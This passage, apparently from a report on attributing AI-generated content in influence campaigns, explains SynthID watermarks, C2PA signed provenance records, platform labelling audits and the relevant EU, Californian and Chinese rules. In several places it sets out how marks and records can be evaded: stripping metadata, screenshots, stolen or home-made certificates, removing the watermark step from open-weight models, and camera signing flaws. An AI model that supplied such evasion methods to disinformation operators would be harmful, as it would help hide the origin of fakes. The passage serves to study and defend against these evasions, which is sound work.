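Somebody had apparently used a Google tool to sharpen the blurry picture, and the tool invented the missing detail. An analyst could have dismissed a real event by treating the watermark as proof of fabrication, or trusted the pilot's invented face by ignoring it. AFP settled the matter by finding the earlier version through an ordinary search.

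Another picture in the same report, of a huge fire near the airport in Erbil, Iraq, also carried a SynthID mark. There had been a fire, but the original photograph showed a far smaller one, with less smoke and duller colours. The mark was the same in both cases, although the Erbil edit exaggerated the fire itself and the Kuwait edit mostly changed details. If the mark's owner simply ignored enhanced photographs, it would miss edits like the one from Erbil.

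Forgers can exploit this without any technical skill. To discredit a genuine photograph of the mayor taking an envelope, someone can have an AI tool brighten it and then circulate the result. The copy would carry a valid watermark even though the scene was real.

Some flags may be errors. Full Fact (2026) reported in October that Google's tool had labelled five pictures shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them denied this. Google then updated the tool. The denials alone don't show that the detector was wrong, because the posters had a reason to deny using AI and may not have known about edits made by a phone or a colleague. But even a low error rate would produce such cases. If politicians posted 5,000 unmarked pictures, a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent would flag about five.

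### Answers from a chatbot

For a long time, most people could check for SynthID only by asking Gemini, which added another source of error. In January 2026 the White House posted a picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest. Another official had posted the same scene with her face composed. The Intercept asked Gemini three times whether the White House picture contained SynthID. Gemini answered first that Google's AI had probably generated or modified the picture, then that it was an authentic photograph, and finally that Google's AI had not made it. The second answer did not mention SynthID, so Gemini may not have used the detector. The White House did not dispute that somebody had doctored the picture, but it remains unknown whether the first or the third answer was wrong about SynthID.

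Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, found that Gemini repeated its verdict on the first file in a chat when asked about a second. He opened four chats, uploaded a genuine file and an AI-generated one to each in different orders, and asked about each file in turn. The fault appeared in all four chats. Google fixed it by 16 July. The fault does not obviously explain the Levy Armstrong case, since Gemini had given different verdicts on different files in the first chat of that case.

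In October 2026 Google opened a separate website for checking pictures and videos. Novak (2026), in *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, tested Gemini with a wholly AI-generated picture of Donald Trump and the Texas politician Ken Paxton on a golf course with Grimace, a McDonald's mascot. Gemini wrongly answered that Grimace had been added to a real photograph. The watermark cannot show which parts of a picture are real, so an answer like this must be based on something else.

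### Why a missing mark proves little

The new website recognises marks only from tools made by Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao. A picture without a readable mark may be a photograph, or it may come from another company's tool or an open-weight model that never marks its output. Somebody may have removed the mark, or the tool may have left a flat-coloured logo unmarked. Sometimes the investigator has used the wrong detector. Schenk noted in July that Gemini could recognise only Google's own marks, so a ChatGPT picture with a SynthID mark would have tested negative there and positive on OpenAI's site.

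If 60 percent of AI-generated pictures carry a mark the detector can read, it will find no mark in the other 40 percent or in nearly all genuine pictures. The likelihood ratio for a negative result is therefore about 0.4. If the odds were even beforehand, a negative result lowers the probability that the picture is AI-generated from 50 to 29 percent. If only 10 percent carry a readable mark, the probability falls only to 47 percent. A campaign's operators can also choose tools that add no mark, so a negative result may mean even less for their pictures.

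## Signed provenance records

A signed provenance record can hold a file's whole history, including the tool that made it, the date and later edits, and anyone can check it. A watermark can hold only a short code, which usually only the company with the key can read. However, the record is stored separately from the picture's pixels, so a screenshot doesn't include it.

The main standard for signed provenance records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera to support it in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Image generators and Adobe's editing software now attach these records too.

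### From camera to viewer

Suppose a photographer for a genuine newspaper takes a picture of the mayor at the dam. Under the specification published by C2PA, a camera that supports the standard does the following:

1. It collects statements about the file, called assertions. They can include the camera model, the time and place, a thumbnail and the action "created".
2. It computes a hash of the file, leaving out the part where the record will go, and adds this hash to the assertions.
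3. It lists the assertions in a document called the claim.
4. It signs the claim with a private key.
5. It stores the assertions, the claim, the signature and a certificate in the picture file.

The hash ties the record to one exact file, so the hash no longer matches if someone changes a pixel or saves the picture again with more compression.

The certificate connects the key to a name. A certificate authority signs it, and a higher authority may have signed that authority's own certificate, forming a chain. The program that checks the record, called a validator, has a trust list of the authorities it accepts at the top of such chains. C2PA maintains a default list. A white paper by C2PA (2025) describes a second list for time-stamp authorities, outside services that certify when a signature existed. Because certificates expire, the time stamp lets a validator confirm that the camera signed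 while its certificate was still in force.

The validator first checks the record's signature and certificate. It then recomputes the file's hash and compares it with the one in the record. The record itself can reach three grades:

| Grade | What the validator has found |
|---|---|
| Well-formed | The record follows the standard's rules |
| Valid | The signature also fits the record, and the certificate was in force |
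| Trusted | The certificate also leads to an authority on the trust list |

The difference between the last two grades matters because anyone can make their own certificate. Brightwater could sign the Courier's pictures under the name of an invented photo agency, and the record would be valid but not trusted.

If an editor crops the picture in software that supports the standard, the software adds a second record that contains the first. The software may delete some of the earlier assertions, such as the location, but it must note the deletion. It must not delete the list of actions or the file's hash.

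### What the signature proves

A trusted record with a matching hash proves that somebody used a certificate holder's key to sign the record's statements about the file, and that neither the statements nor the file has changed since. It does not prove that the statements are true. C2PA's guiding principles exclude judging whether the information in a record is good or bad.

The signature also doesn't identify the user. According to the version history in C2PA's *Content Credentials*, version 2.0 of the standard removed the fields for identified people in January 2024, and the new default trust list covers certificates for hardware and software. A record from an image generator therefore usually identifies the company's tool but not the account that used it. This fully or partly answers the question of which model made the image.

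A separate specification, *Identity Assertion*, lets people and organisations sign chosen assertions in their own name by adding a second signature with their own credential. A news agency could use it to vouch for a photograph taken with any camera. The World Privacy Forum notes that some users of the standard want creators' names always attached to their work, to protect their rights, while other creators do not want to be identified. C2PA asks toolmakers to leave the choice to users, but a toolmaker could ignore this. The choice makes little difference to a covert campaign, because its operators have no reason to volunteer their names.

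### The camera that signed an AI picture

Nikon launched a signing service for its Z6 III camera on 27 August 2025, mainly for media organisations and creators whose work requires a high level of trust. On 4 September it confirmed a fault and suspended the service. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that the photographer Adam Horshack found the fault in the multiple-exposure mode, which combines several shots into one picture. He first got the camera to sign a picture from a camera that had no certificate. He then converted an AI-generated image of a pug flying a plane into Nikon's raw format and used it in a multiple exposure, and the camera signed the result.

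The cryptography worked as designed, and a genuine Nikon camera had signed the file with its own key. Only the implied claim that the camera had photographed the scene was false.

Later that month Nikon told customers that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued. This was the right response, but it also took away the proof attached to honest photographers' pictures. Cameras that already had a certificate could keep signing after Nikon suspended the service, until their owners connected them to its cloud service.

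Many viewers would never have learned of the revocation because validators did not check for it by default. When Horshack forced the check, his pictures failed, as they should. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, date the revocation to November 2025. When they examined one of Horshack's AI pictures months later, an Adobe tool reported the signature as valid and another validator, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid, but neither mentioned the revocation.

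The cause lies partly in the standard, which makes checking for revocation optional to protect privacy. A validator that queries an authority about a certificate reveals that somebody is looking at a file signed with it. C2PA's definition of a valid record requires only that the validator has not received a notice of revocation, so a validator that never checks can still report the record as valid. A signing tool should store the authority's confirmation that the certificate is good, but it obtains that confirmation before signing, so the confirmation cannot show a later revocation. Golaszewski and colleagues propose that validators download complete lists of revoked certificates, which doesn't reveal which certificate the viewer's file uses. C2PA forbids signing tools to use such lists, arguing that they can be large and slow to download.

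Golaszewski and colleagues found other weaknesses that matter for investigators:

- **Location.** Google's Pixel 10 Pro keeps a picture's coordinates in a part of the file that the signature does not cover. The researchers changed them, and a validator displayed the false location without a warning. A campaign could move a riot to another city this way.
- **Date.** Nothing in the signed data refers to the time-stamp, so an attacker can replace it. Since an authority stamps the current time, the easiest use would be to make an old picture look recent.
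- **Expiry.** A picture from a pilot project of Arizona's Secretary of State passed the check in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. The researchers blame such failures partly on expired certificates.

Golaszewski and colleagues also report that the programme that certifies products as conforming to the standard involves no technical review. C2PA adopted some of their suggestions in version 2.3 in January 2026, but the researchers say that version 2.4 addresses none of their remaining concerns. They call the standard a promising idea but advise against relying on it yet for journalism or legal evidence.

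### A valid record and a contradictory watermark

In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) produced pictures, without needing a faulty camera, that had both a valid record listing only human editing and a watermark identifying them as AI-generated. They call this contradiction an "Integrity Clash". It can arise because validators check the record, watermark detectors check the pixels, and neither uses the other's result.

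Researchers generated 500 images with the open-weight model Stable Diffusion XL and added Pixel Seal, an invisible watermark from Meta with a 256-bit code. They counted the watermark as present if the detector read more than 75 percent of the bits correctly. An unmarked image scores about 50 percent by chance. They then signed copies of the images with one of two records, using a certificate they made themselves, and submitted one image to a public website that checks C2PA records.

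| Record attached to the AI picture | What the website displayed |
|---|---|
| None | No credential |
| "Created" by Stable Diffusion XL, with AI given as the source | AI-generated, with the model's name |
| "Edited" in "PhotoEditor/2.0", with no source given | Human-edited, with no mention of AI |

The only warning was that the website did not recognise the certificate's issuer. Nemecek and colleagues point out that a certificate from a listed authority would remove this warning, but they did not test one.

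They also compressed or cropped the pictures, or degraded them to imitate a screenshot, before attaching the misleading record. The detector still read at least 90 percent of the bits in every picture. They then wrote a check that compares the record with the watermark. It correctly classified all 3,500 test pictures, which were divided into seven groups of 500.

That perfect score mainly shows that one strong watermark survives mild handling, since the joint check applied a simple rule to files that the researchers had built to fit its categories. If an operator removes the watermark before signing, the check will find no contradiction. The rule could also flag innocent pictures, because a contradiction shows that a record is incomplete but not that anyone lied. For example, if a picture editor who didn't know about the AI sharpening had cropped the photograph of the American pilot in Kuwait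 in software that signs its work, the new record would have listed only human editing.

Nemecek and colleagues are only partly right that the standard permits a signer to leave out the AI origin. Since version 2.1, a record for new or edited content has to state whether the tool created the content or opened an existing file. C2PA's implementation guidance says that a record of newly created content must also give its source, with a specific value for generative AI. The misleading record appears to have stated neither action, which would break the rules, but the website displayed it anyway. However, a tool that opens an existing file does not have to find out where the file came from. An operator could take a screenshot of an AI picture, crop it in Photoshop and export it with a record that Adobe's software signed. Nemecek and colleagues describe a similar route through Photoshop but did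 not try it.

### Recovering a stripped record

A company can keep a copy of each record in a database and recover it when a file has lost its own. C2PA provides two ways to find the right copy. The company can put an invisible watermark in the picture with a reference number that leads to the record. Or it can compute a fingerprint, a short code based on a simplified version of the picture, and search its database for a match. Slightly altered copies get the same or a similar code. Fingerprinting leaves the picture unchanged, but two different pictures can have the same fingerprint, so a person has to confirm each match.

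Microsoft's *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) examines how much combining signing, watermarking and fingerprinting helps. It assumes that a company has signed a picture on its own secure servers, watermarked it and stored its fingerprint, and it rates 60 combinations of results that a later check could return.

| Record in the file | Watermark | Fingerprint | Confidence | Combinations |
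|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the file | Any result | Any result | High | 16 |
| Missing or doesn't match | Leads to a stored record that matches the file | Match or no access | High | 4 |
| Missing or doesn't match | Leads to a stored record that doesn't match | Any result | Low | 10 |
| Missing or doesn't match | Unreadable, or no stored record | Match | Lowest | 18 |
| Missing or doesn't match | Unreadable, or no stored record | No match or no access | None | 12 |

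"High confidence" means that the file is the one the company signed and that the signed statements have not been altered. Both high-confidence routes require the file to match a hash exactly. Young and colleagues give the lowest grade to a record found by fingerprint, even if its hash matches the file exactly, because fingerprints are imprecise. That is hard to justify, since an exact hash match proves the same thing however the checker found the record.

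Pictures from a campaign will rarely reach the top grade, because social networks usually recompress them. This changes the hash, so a watermark would lead to a record that no longer matches the file. Young and colleagues recommend hiding such results from the public and making them available to forensic investigators. A low-confidence match can still be very useful for attribution, because it may show which company's tool made the original and when. If the reference number is unique to one picture and the company has kept the relevant records, it might also be able to find the account that requested the picture.

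A recovered record can also belong to a different image, because copying a watermark from one image to another copies the reference number too. Comparing fingerprints helps detect this, since the second image should not match the fingerprint of the first.

### Making real pictures look fake, and the reverse

Young and colleagues also describe "reversal" attacks, in which provenance methods lead viewers to the wrong conclusion. To make a real photograph look fake, an attacker uses an AI tool to change an unimportant detail. The tool signs an accurate record that AI modified the picture, and a poorly designed website then labels the whole picture as AI-generated. Young and colleagues suggest that validators show a thumbnail of the original and mark the area that changed, so viewers can judge whether the edit mattered. This works only if the record contains those details and is still attached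 to the picture.

An attacker can make an AI picture look real by removing its record and watermark, taking a screen capture, and signing the capture with a stolen certificate and a false claim that a camera took it. The defence is to revoke the certificate, but this works only if somebody notices the theft and validators check for revocations. The Nikon case shows how slowly that can happen. Horshack owned the camera, so he didn't need to steal anything.

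Young and colleagues see signing on devices that users control as the weak point. A company can guard the keys on its own servers, but the owner of a computer can usually alter any program on it, including the one that writes the record. They conclude that ordinary offline cameras cannot give high-confidence results without secure hardware. Version 2.3 of the standard introduced security levels for certificates, which could in future let validators distinguish well-protected signers from poorly protected ones.

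Young and colleagues reasoned through cases in their study and did not run the attacks. Microsoft co-founded C2PA and has an interest in its success, which makes the study's more pessimistic conclusions more credible. One of these conclusions is that state actors will be able to defeat signed records, watermarks and fingerprints. The proposed procedure also has a gap, because a checker that finds a valid record matching the file doesn't look at the watermark. A picture like those of Nemecek and colleagues, signed with a trusted certificate, would therefore pass with high confidence.

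### A standard for honest publishers

Defenders of C2PA reply that it was never meant to catch liars. The specification calls for voluntary adoption, and Young and colleagues describe signed records as ideal for "well-intentioned actors" who want to disclose where content came from. On this view, a newspaper signs its photographs so that readers can recognise them, just as a company signs its software. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls a record "evidence of provenance when present and silent when absent".

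This defence of the design is reasonable, but the design limits what the standard can do for attribution, because operators who want to hide will not sign, or will sign something false. Golaszewski and colleagues object that some promotional material overstates what the standard can do.

Signed originals can still help expose a campaign that imitates or alters genuine material. AFP had to search Telegram for the earlier version of the Kuwait photograph, whereas a signed original would have shown at once what the AI tool had changed. Signatures can also help when a fake video carries a real newspaper's logo, but this depends on how consistently the newspaper signs its videos. Suppose it signs 99 percent of them, and investigators have the file as it was first published. A forgery never has the newspaper's signature, so a missing signature is 1 ÷ 0.01, or 100, times as likely if the video is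 fake as if it is genuine. If the newspaper signs only 30 percent, the ratio is 1 ÷ 0.70, about 1.4. Where a platform has removed the records, a missing signature does not help distinguish fake videos from genuine ones.

Operators may also leave records in their files without noticing, which turns a deliberate mark into an incidental trace. A record can contain the name of the AI tool, the date, the camera's details and thumbnails of the pictures used in a composite. A thumbnail could show investigators the genuine photograph an operator used to make a fake.

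Certificates can also link sites. If the Courier and the Tribune published pictures signed with the same home-made certificate, the same person or group almost certainly signed both, because signing requires a private key that nobody else has. Such a link is harder to fake than a shared advertising code. A signature from Adobe's software on both sites would be almost no evidence of a link, since many unrelated customers use the same program.

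## How much campaign material carries a mark

Nobody appears to have counted how many of the articles, posts and pictures in influence campaigns contain a watermark or a signed record. The best available evidence is indirect and covers which tools add marks, what social media platforms do with those marks, and which tools known operators have used.

### Which companies mark their output

Marking spread quickly in 2026, mainly because of European Union law. By the end of the year, three leading developers marked their output as follows.

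| Company | Text | Images | Audio | Video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID | SynthID and signed record | SynthID | SynthID and signed record |
| OpenAI | textGrain, for ChatGPT users in the EU | SynthID and signed record | SynthID | Sora discontinued |
| Anthropic | A version of SynthID, worldwide | Signed record | – | – |

OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced SynthID for images on 19 May. Audio followed on 31 July and text on 5 October. Google DeepMind (2026) reported more than 100 billion items marked with SynthID as of May, and listed the voice company ElevenLabs among the new adopters. Google's *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* had earlier reported 20 billion. These totals measure how much the participating tools produce, but not what share of AI-generated pictures carries a mark.

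OpenAI's text marking is likely to miss some of the text that influence operators produce. OpenAI marks ChatGPT's text only in the EU and doesn't explain how it decides where a user is. If it uses IP addresses, the Russian users who promoted the Burke Institute through VPNs would have received unmarked text whenever the VPN's server was outside the EU. Customers who connect their own software to OpenAI's models get marked text only if they switch the feature on. A script that rewrites hundreds of news stories would normally connect this way, so its articles would be long enough for a detector to read but would have no watermark by default.

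Anthropic marks Claude's text in every region because it has no durable way to limit the mark to one. According to InfoQ (2026), the marked text includes what customers request through their own software or other companies' cloud services.

OpenAI has also reported that, at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, its textGrain detector caught 69 percent of marked texts in Spanish and 42 percent in Romanian, the best and worst results among the EU's 24 official languages. At these rates, a positive result is only 42 to 69 times as likely for a marked text as for an unmarked one. OpenAI can strengthen the mark where detection is weak. Testing all of a site's articles would again give a much clearer answer than testing one.

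### Who can run a detector

Anyone can check pictures, audio files and PDFs for OpenAI's marks on the company's website. OpenAI also offers the check to developers. In the example in OpenAI's *Content provenance*, the check returns the issuer, the model and the time of generation to the second for an image with a signed record. The result has no field for an account, and OpenAI says its marks contain no details about the user or the prompt.

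The generation time could still be useful. An investigator with 200 pictures from one campaign could chart the hours when they were generated. That is better evidence of working hours than posting times, although a script can also generate pictures overnight. OpenAI could also search its logs for requests made at those times. The response has the same two fields for SynthID, but they are empty in the example because the check found no watermark.

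Text is harder to check. According to the law firm PLMJ, the EU's code of practice restricts text-watermark detection to specialists because such detection is less reliable. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), the code also guarantees free access to detectors for regulators, police, news media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and civil society groups. Anthropic's private preview is open to most of these groups. OpenAI accepts applications from research, academic and similar institutions that study the technology itself, so a newsroom investigating a campaign may not qualify.

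When the EU's rules took effect in August 2026, Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, found public detectors for only six of 13 companies. Only one of these detectors recognised every image made with its own company's tool. Indicator described the seven missing detectors as an apparent breach of the law, but the EU gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply.

### What platforms do with the marks

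Files often still carry their marks when users upload them to a platform. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) lists nine platforms that say they look for such marks, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. The list does not include X or Telegram. Three audits tested how platforms handle uploads of AI-generated pictures and videos.

| Audit | Sample | Posts with an AI label |
|---|---|---|
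| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube | 169 (33%) |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos, same platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 15 of 105 (14%) |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 59 uploads from ten AI tools | Instagram 14 of 17, YouTube 5 of 8, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17 (61% overall) |

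The last audit is *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026). The rise in Instagram's labelling is probably real despite the small sample. Indicator's March test used tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, and in September Instagram labelled all five files from those companies. If its labelling rate were still only one in seven, the chance of it labelling all five would be about 1 in 17,000, assuming independent results.

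Platforms often miss marks they claim to read. TikTok says it detects C2PA records, but it labelled neither of the OpenAI files, both of which had one. In March, Instagram labelled some Meta AI images that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, according to IPTC, a standards body for news media. Meta AI identifies its images with a field in ordinary metadata, and the other platforms may not have looked for it.

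X doesn't disclose how it detects AI content. Apart from files made with its own Grok, it labelled every file that carried SynthID (from Gemini, OpenAI and Runway) and no others. It missed the files from Adobe and the video editor CapCut, which had C2PA records but no SynthID. X may therefore be checking for SynthID, though it could also be reading C2PA records from only some companies.

The Runway file shows that a mark can be ambiguous even when it survives. Google DeepMind did not list Runway among SynthID's adopters, so the picture may have come from another company's model that Runway offers to its customers. In that case the watermark would identify the model's developer, but the customer's account would be in Runway's records.

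Rijsbosch and colleagues also downloaded their posts. Most of the original signals were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's checkers can read. A picture saved from social media will therefore seldom have its signed record, but it may still contain SynthID. The platform's label may also preserve part of what the record contained. YouTube's description of an AI label sometimes includes a source, such as "Info from OpenAI", which at least partly identifies the model when the file no longer does.

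Posts by real users are labelled less often than the test uploads. Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 400 posts found by searching for words such as "flood", "war" and "trump". They judged 43 to be deepfakes, meaning generated or manipulated content that looked authentic, and 14 of these (33 percent) had a label. With so few posts, the true rate could plausibly be from 20 to 48 percent. The rate may be lower than for the test uploads because users strip marks before posting, choose tools that add none, or repost files from platforms that have already removed them.

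A label isn't always evidence of a mark, because creators can add labels themselves. Creators had added about 40 percent of the labels on Instagram and TikTok, the two platforms where the researchers could tell who had added them. But five posts that the expert annotators had judged genuine or unclear carried an AI label, so labels did reveal some things that people missed.

These posts came from all kinds of users, and the study did not establish whether any belonged to an influence campaign. Operators trying to hide probably leave fewer marks than ordinary users do.

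### Models that users run themselves

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic add watermarks on their own servers, where users cannot interfere, but someone who downloads an open-weight model controls the whole process. In the green-list method, for example, the software adjusts the model's scores for possible next words after the model has calculated them, so a user can skip that step and get unmarked text. Users of the image model Stable Diffusion could likewise disable its watermark by removing one line of code, as Pierre Fernandez and colleagues noted in *The Stable Signature* (2023).

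A developer can instead build the mark into the model's parameters, for example by training the model to imitate its own watermarked output until it favours green tokens unaided. Users then have no separate watermarking step to skip. But they also change the parameters when they retrain a model on new material, average its parameters with another model's, or round them so that the model fits on a smaller computer. In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025), Thibaud Gloaguen and colleagues tested whether existing text watermarks survive such changes and concluded that they do not.

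This weakness affects the models that CopyCop probably uses. Dolphin and Lexi are retrained versions of Llama 3, so even if Meta had built a mark into the original, it might not have survived in them. *GaussMark* (2025), by Adam Block, Ayush Sekhari and Alexander Rakhlin, describes a different design that adds a little random noise to a model's parameters, which someone with the secret key can detect in the text. They found the mark fairly robust to edits and to translation into another language and back, but this doesn't show that it would survive retraining of the model.

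Even a durable method would apply only to new models, since developers cannot recall copies people have already downloaded. The first draft of the EU's code suggested encoding such marks in the weights of open-weight models during training. In its *Input to the Second Draft of the First Code of Practice* (2026), the human rights group WITNESS urged the drafters to keep this measure, but the final version softened it. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that models as such fall outside Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which covers the systems people build with them, and that the European Commission only encourages marking at the model level.

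### What the law requires

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in machine-readable form. It has applied since 2 August 2026, or since 2 December for systems already on the market. Article 50(4) requires professional users to label deepfakes visibly. They must also label AI-generated text about matters of public interest unless people have reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that purely personal use is exempt. The Brightwater employees would have to label a fake picture of the mayor, but a covert operator is unlikely to obey. The duty on providers matters more for attribution because it doesn't depend on the operator's honesty.

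The code of practice, published on 10 June 2026, is a voluntary way to show compliance. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) summarises its main measures. Under the code, providers generally combine signed metadata with a watermark, but use a watermark alone for free-form text of 200 tokens or more. By 2 February 2027 they must also make their watermark detectors interoperable, for instance by adding a publicly readable signpost that shows which detector to use. Investigators would then not need to try each company's detector in turn.

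According to the European Commission, 266 organisations had signed the code by 18 November, including Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic. DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement described testing open-weight models from both. The two companies must still obey Article 50 if they offer AI systems in the EU.

None of these EU measures requires a mark that identifies the user. The code mentions logging (recording everything a system generates) only as an option. Californian and Chinese rules require more specific marks.

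| Rules | What the hidden mark must show | Could it lead to an account? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | That AI generated or manipulated the content | Only if the provider also keeps suitable logs |
| California's AI Transparency Act | The provider, the system and its version, the time, and a unique identifier | Yes, if the provider can match the identifier to a user |
| China's labelling measures | The provider's name or code, and a reference number for the content | Yes, if the provider can match the number to a user |

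California's act covers images, video and audio from providers with more than a million monthly users, but not text. According to CREATe, a copyright research centre in Glasgow, it came into force on the same day as Article 50. Providers' public detectors are not allowed to reveal personal information, so an outsider could read the identifier but would need the company's help, or a court order, to learn whose it was.

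China's measures, which took effect on 1 September 2025, also require visible labels. A user can ask for output without one, but the provider must then keep that user's details in its logs for at least six months. This rule comes closest to helping investigators name an account, because it applies to people who want their AI content to look genuine. But only the provider and the Chinese authorities can see those logs, so they would be of little use to a foreign investigator studying a campaign that serves the Chinese state.

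### Marks in actual investigations

The main public reports on AI-assisted campaigns by Recorded Future, Graphika, DFRLab, Alethea, VIGINUM, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta base their conclusions about operators and sponsors on prompt leaks, shared infrastructure, login traces and provider records. None appears to base such a conclusion on a watermark or signed record. One reason is that CopyCop, Falsos Amigos and the French agency LKM published most of their known articles before OpenAI and Anthropic began to mark text.

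Marks have helped fact-checkers tell whether AI made or altered a picture. SynthID helped them do this for the fake pictures of Mitch McConnell and of Nicolás Maduro's arrest, and for the sharpened photograph of the American pilot in Kuwait. None of these checks showed who had made the picture.

People can check for visible logos without a detector. In November 2025 NBC News examined fake videos of Ukrainian soldiers surrendering or weeping, some of which still showed the logo of OpenAI's video generator Sora in a corner. Viewers may not notice them. Of 141 AI-generated or 3D-rendered posts in the sample that Rijsbosch and colleagues annotated, 31 contained a visible disclosure, and in 14 of those it was only a small Gemini sign. Operators can also crop or blur a logo, so one that remains suggests carelessness, or that the person posting the video did not make it.

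The pro-Russian campaign Operation Overload floods fact-checkers and newsrooms with fake stories for them to investigate. In June 2025 the research groups CheckFirst and Reset Tech reported on its pictures of Muslim migrants supposedly rioting in Berlin and Paris. SightEngine's image classifier gave a 99 percent likelihood that the pictures came from Flux, an image model by the German company Black Forest Labs. The company told WIRED that its safeguards include provenance metadata, which lets platforms identify AI-generated content, but a Reset Tech researcher told WIRED that the images they had reviewed contained no metadata.

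The metadata could be missing for at least two reasons. The operators may have used a service that added metadata, which they or a platform later removed, or they may have run an open-weight version of Flux with software that never added any. Investigators cannot tell from the missing metadata which happened, and only in the first case might a company still have a record of the account.

Pictures from other generators may sometimes also get the classifier's 99 percent score, so that score is not the probability that Flux made the pictures. Black Forest Labs has since signed the EU's code, but that does not change the copies of Flux people already have.

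The known campaigns also give a rough idea of how much of their material would carry a mark if the operators made it with the same tools in December 2026.

| Campaign | Tools | Would the material carry a mark? |
|---|---|---|
| CopyCop | Llama models on its own servers | No |
| LKM's fake news sites | Claude | Yes, in most articles |
| Falsos Amigos | DALL-E for four logos, unknown for articles | Probably in the logos if they had enough colour variation; unknown for the articles |
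| Burke Institute | ChatGPT for comments and logos, copied articles on the website | In many of the logos; in few comments, because most are short and the users might not count as being in the EU; not in the articles |
| Campaign against Sanae Takaichi | Unknown, but apparently not OpenAI's models | Unknown |
| Operation Overload | Flux for some pictures | Only if the operators used a service that marks its output |

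These judgments are inferences from the companies' current policies, and the campaigns aren't a random sample. LKM's sites are the clearest case where a text watermark would have helped. Outsiders who found the 70 or so sites before Anthropic did and had access to its detector could have learned that Claude wrote the articles. They still wouldn't have known that LKM ran the sites, but they would have known to ask Anthropic.

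## How operators respond to exposure, and how traces are planted

Two well-documented Russian operations, CopyCop and Doppelgänger, have a mixed record of removing incidental traces after exposure. CopyCop's operators could have deleted every leaked prompt from their sites the day after Recorded Future described them. If operators always did this, an incidental trace would disappear after helping one investigation.

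### The Pyramid of Pain

Computer security has a standard way of ranking clues by how hard they are for an adversary to change. *The Pyramid of Pain* (Bianco, 2014) sorts the clues that hackers leave into six levels, from those that are trivial to change to those that hackers can change only by learning a new way of working. *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) explains that the higher the level at which defenders can recognise an attack, the harder it is for the attacker to evade them. The table applies the six levels to influence campaigns.

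| Bianco's level, lowest first | Equivalent in an influence campaign | Cost of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Hash values | Identical copies of an image file | None, since any edit changes the hash |
| IP addresses | The server behind a site | A new hosting account |
| Domain names | The site's address | A small fee, and readers who follow old links |
| Network and host artifacts | Leaked prompts, tracking codes, image file names, login names | From almost nothing to the loss of visitor statistics or income |
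| Tools | The language model, the publishing script | Time to build and test a replacement |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | Rewriting other outlets' news, inventing journalists | New habits for everyone involved |

The pyramid ranks clues by how long they are likely to stay useful, not by how much they prove. Bianco calls hashes the most certain clues but probably the least useful, because attackers can change them even by accident. Clues near the top are harder to change but prove less. CopyCop would struggle to stop rewriting other people's articles with a language model, but so many sites do this that the habit hardly distinguishes CopyCop from them.

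The pyramid is also about blocking the next attack, whereas attribution often concerns past activity. The CGTN Digital manager who ran Actu Méridien could have changed his login name in a minute, but doing so after VIGINUM found it would not have removed the evidence.

### What CopyCop changed and what it kept

CopyCop registered nearly all of its 120 new domains in May 2024, just after Recorded Future's first report, so comparing the old sites with the new ones gives a rough before-and-after test.

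CopyCop's operators moved most sites from Russian servers to American ones and left fewer traces of AI in the articles. They also stopped using their Matomo server, which had collected visitor statistics for the whole network. Anyone who queried that server could get a list of CopyCop's sites, and Recorded Future had relied on it. By abandoning the server, the operators lost their detailed traffic figures.

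But the operators kept naming image files after the headlines of the articles they copied, even though the first report had explained that these names exposed the copied articles. On 17 May two of the new sites uploaded a picture whose file name contained the full headline of an Epoch Times story from the day before. The operators had given up a useful service but did not make a change that would have taken a line or two of code. They also made a new mistake: more than 250 articles on 58 sites had headlines that began "Special Report" followed by a two-digit number, probably a leftover from the model, and different sites gave the same story different numbers.

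Recorded Future found the new domains partly by searching for reused image names, so it was less likely to find sites where the operators had fixed the problem. The results therefore show that CopyCop kept making the mistake, but not how often it avoided it.

By September, the network had set up at least 300 more sites in 2025, and Recorded Future judged that its methods had improved only marginally. The operators had begun to publish copies of some sites at addresses that combined two of their domains, so that a copy would stay online if one domain went down. They had also put most of their 35 new American-themed sites behind Cloudflare, but almost certainly ran all 35 on one server. A site posing as a German fact-checker was on a Russian server that almost certainly also hosted Dougan's personal projects.

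The operators' most important change, the switch to Llama models on their own servers, probably made leaks more likely. Retraining a model to stop refusing requests can make it worse at following instructions, and leftover text on the sites suggests that the operators had trouble getting the models to return the JSON they asked for. In June 2025 a supposed exclusive about Russian plans to attack Ukraine ended with a note that its tone was "objective and factual". The collection by Icard and colleagues, which begins almost seven months after the first exposure, still includes leaks from 50 of 84 sites.

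The operators may have learned more about tracking codes. The twelve Storm-1516 sites in DFRLab's Armenian study shared none, although the operators may also have had no use for them there.

### Doppelgänger's move to new domains

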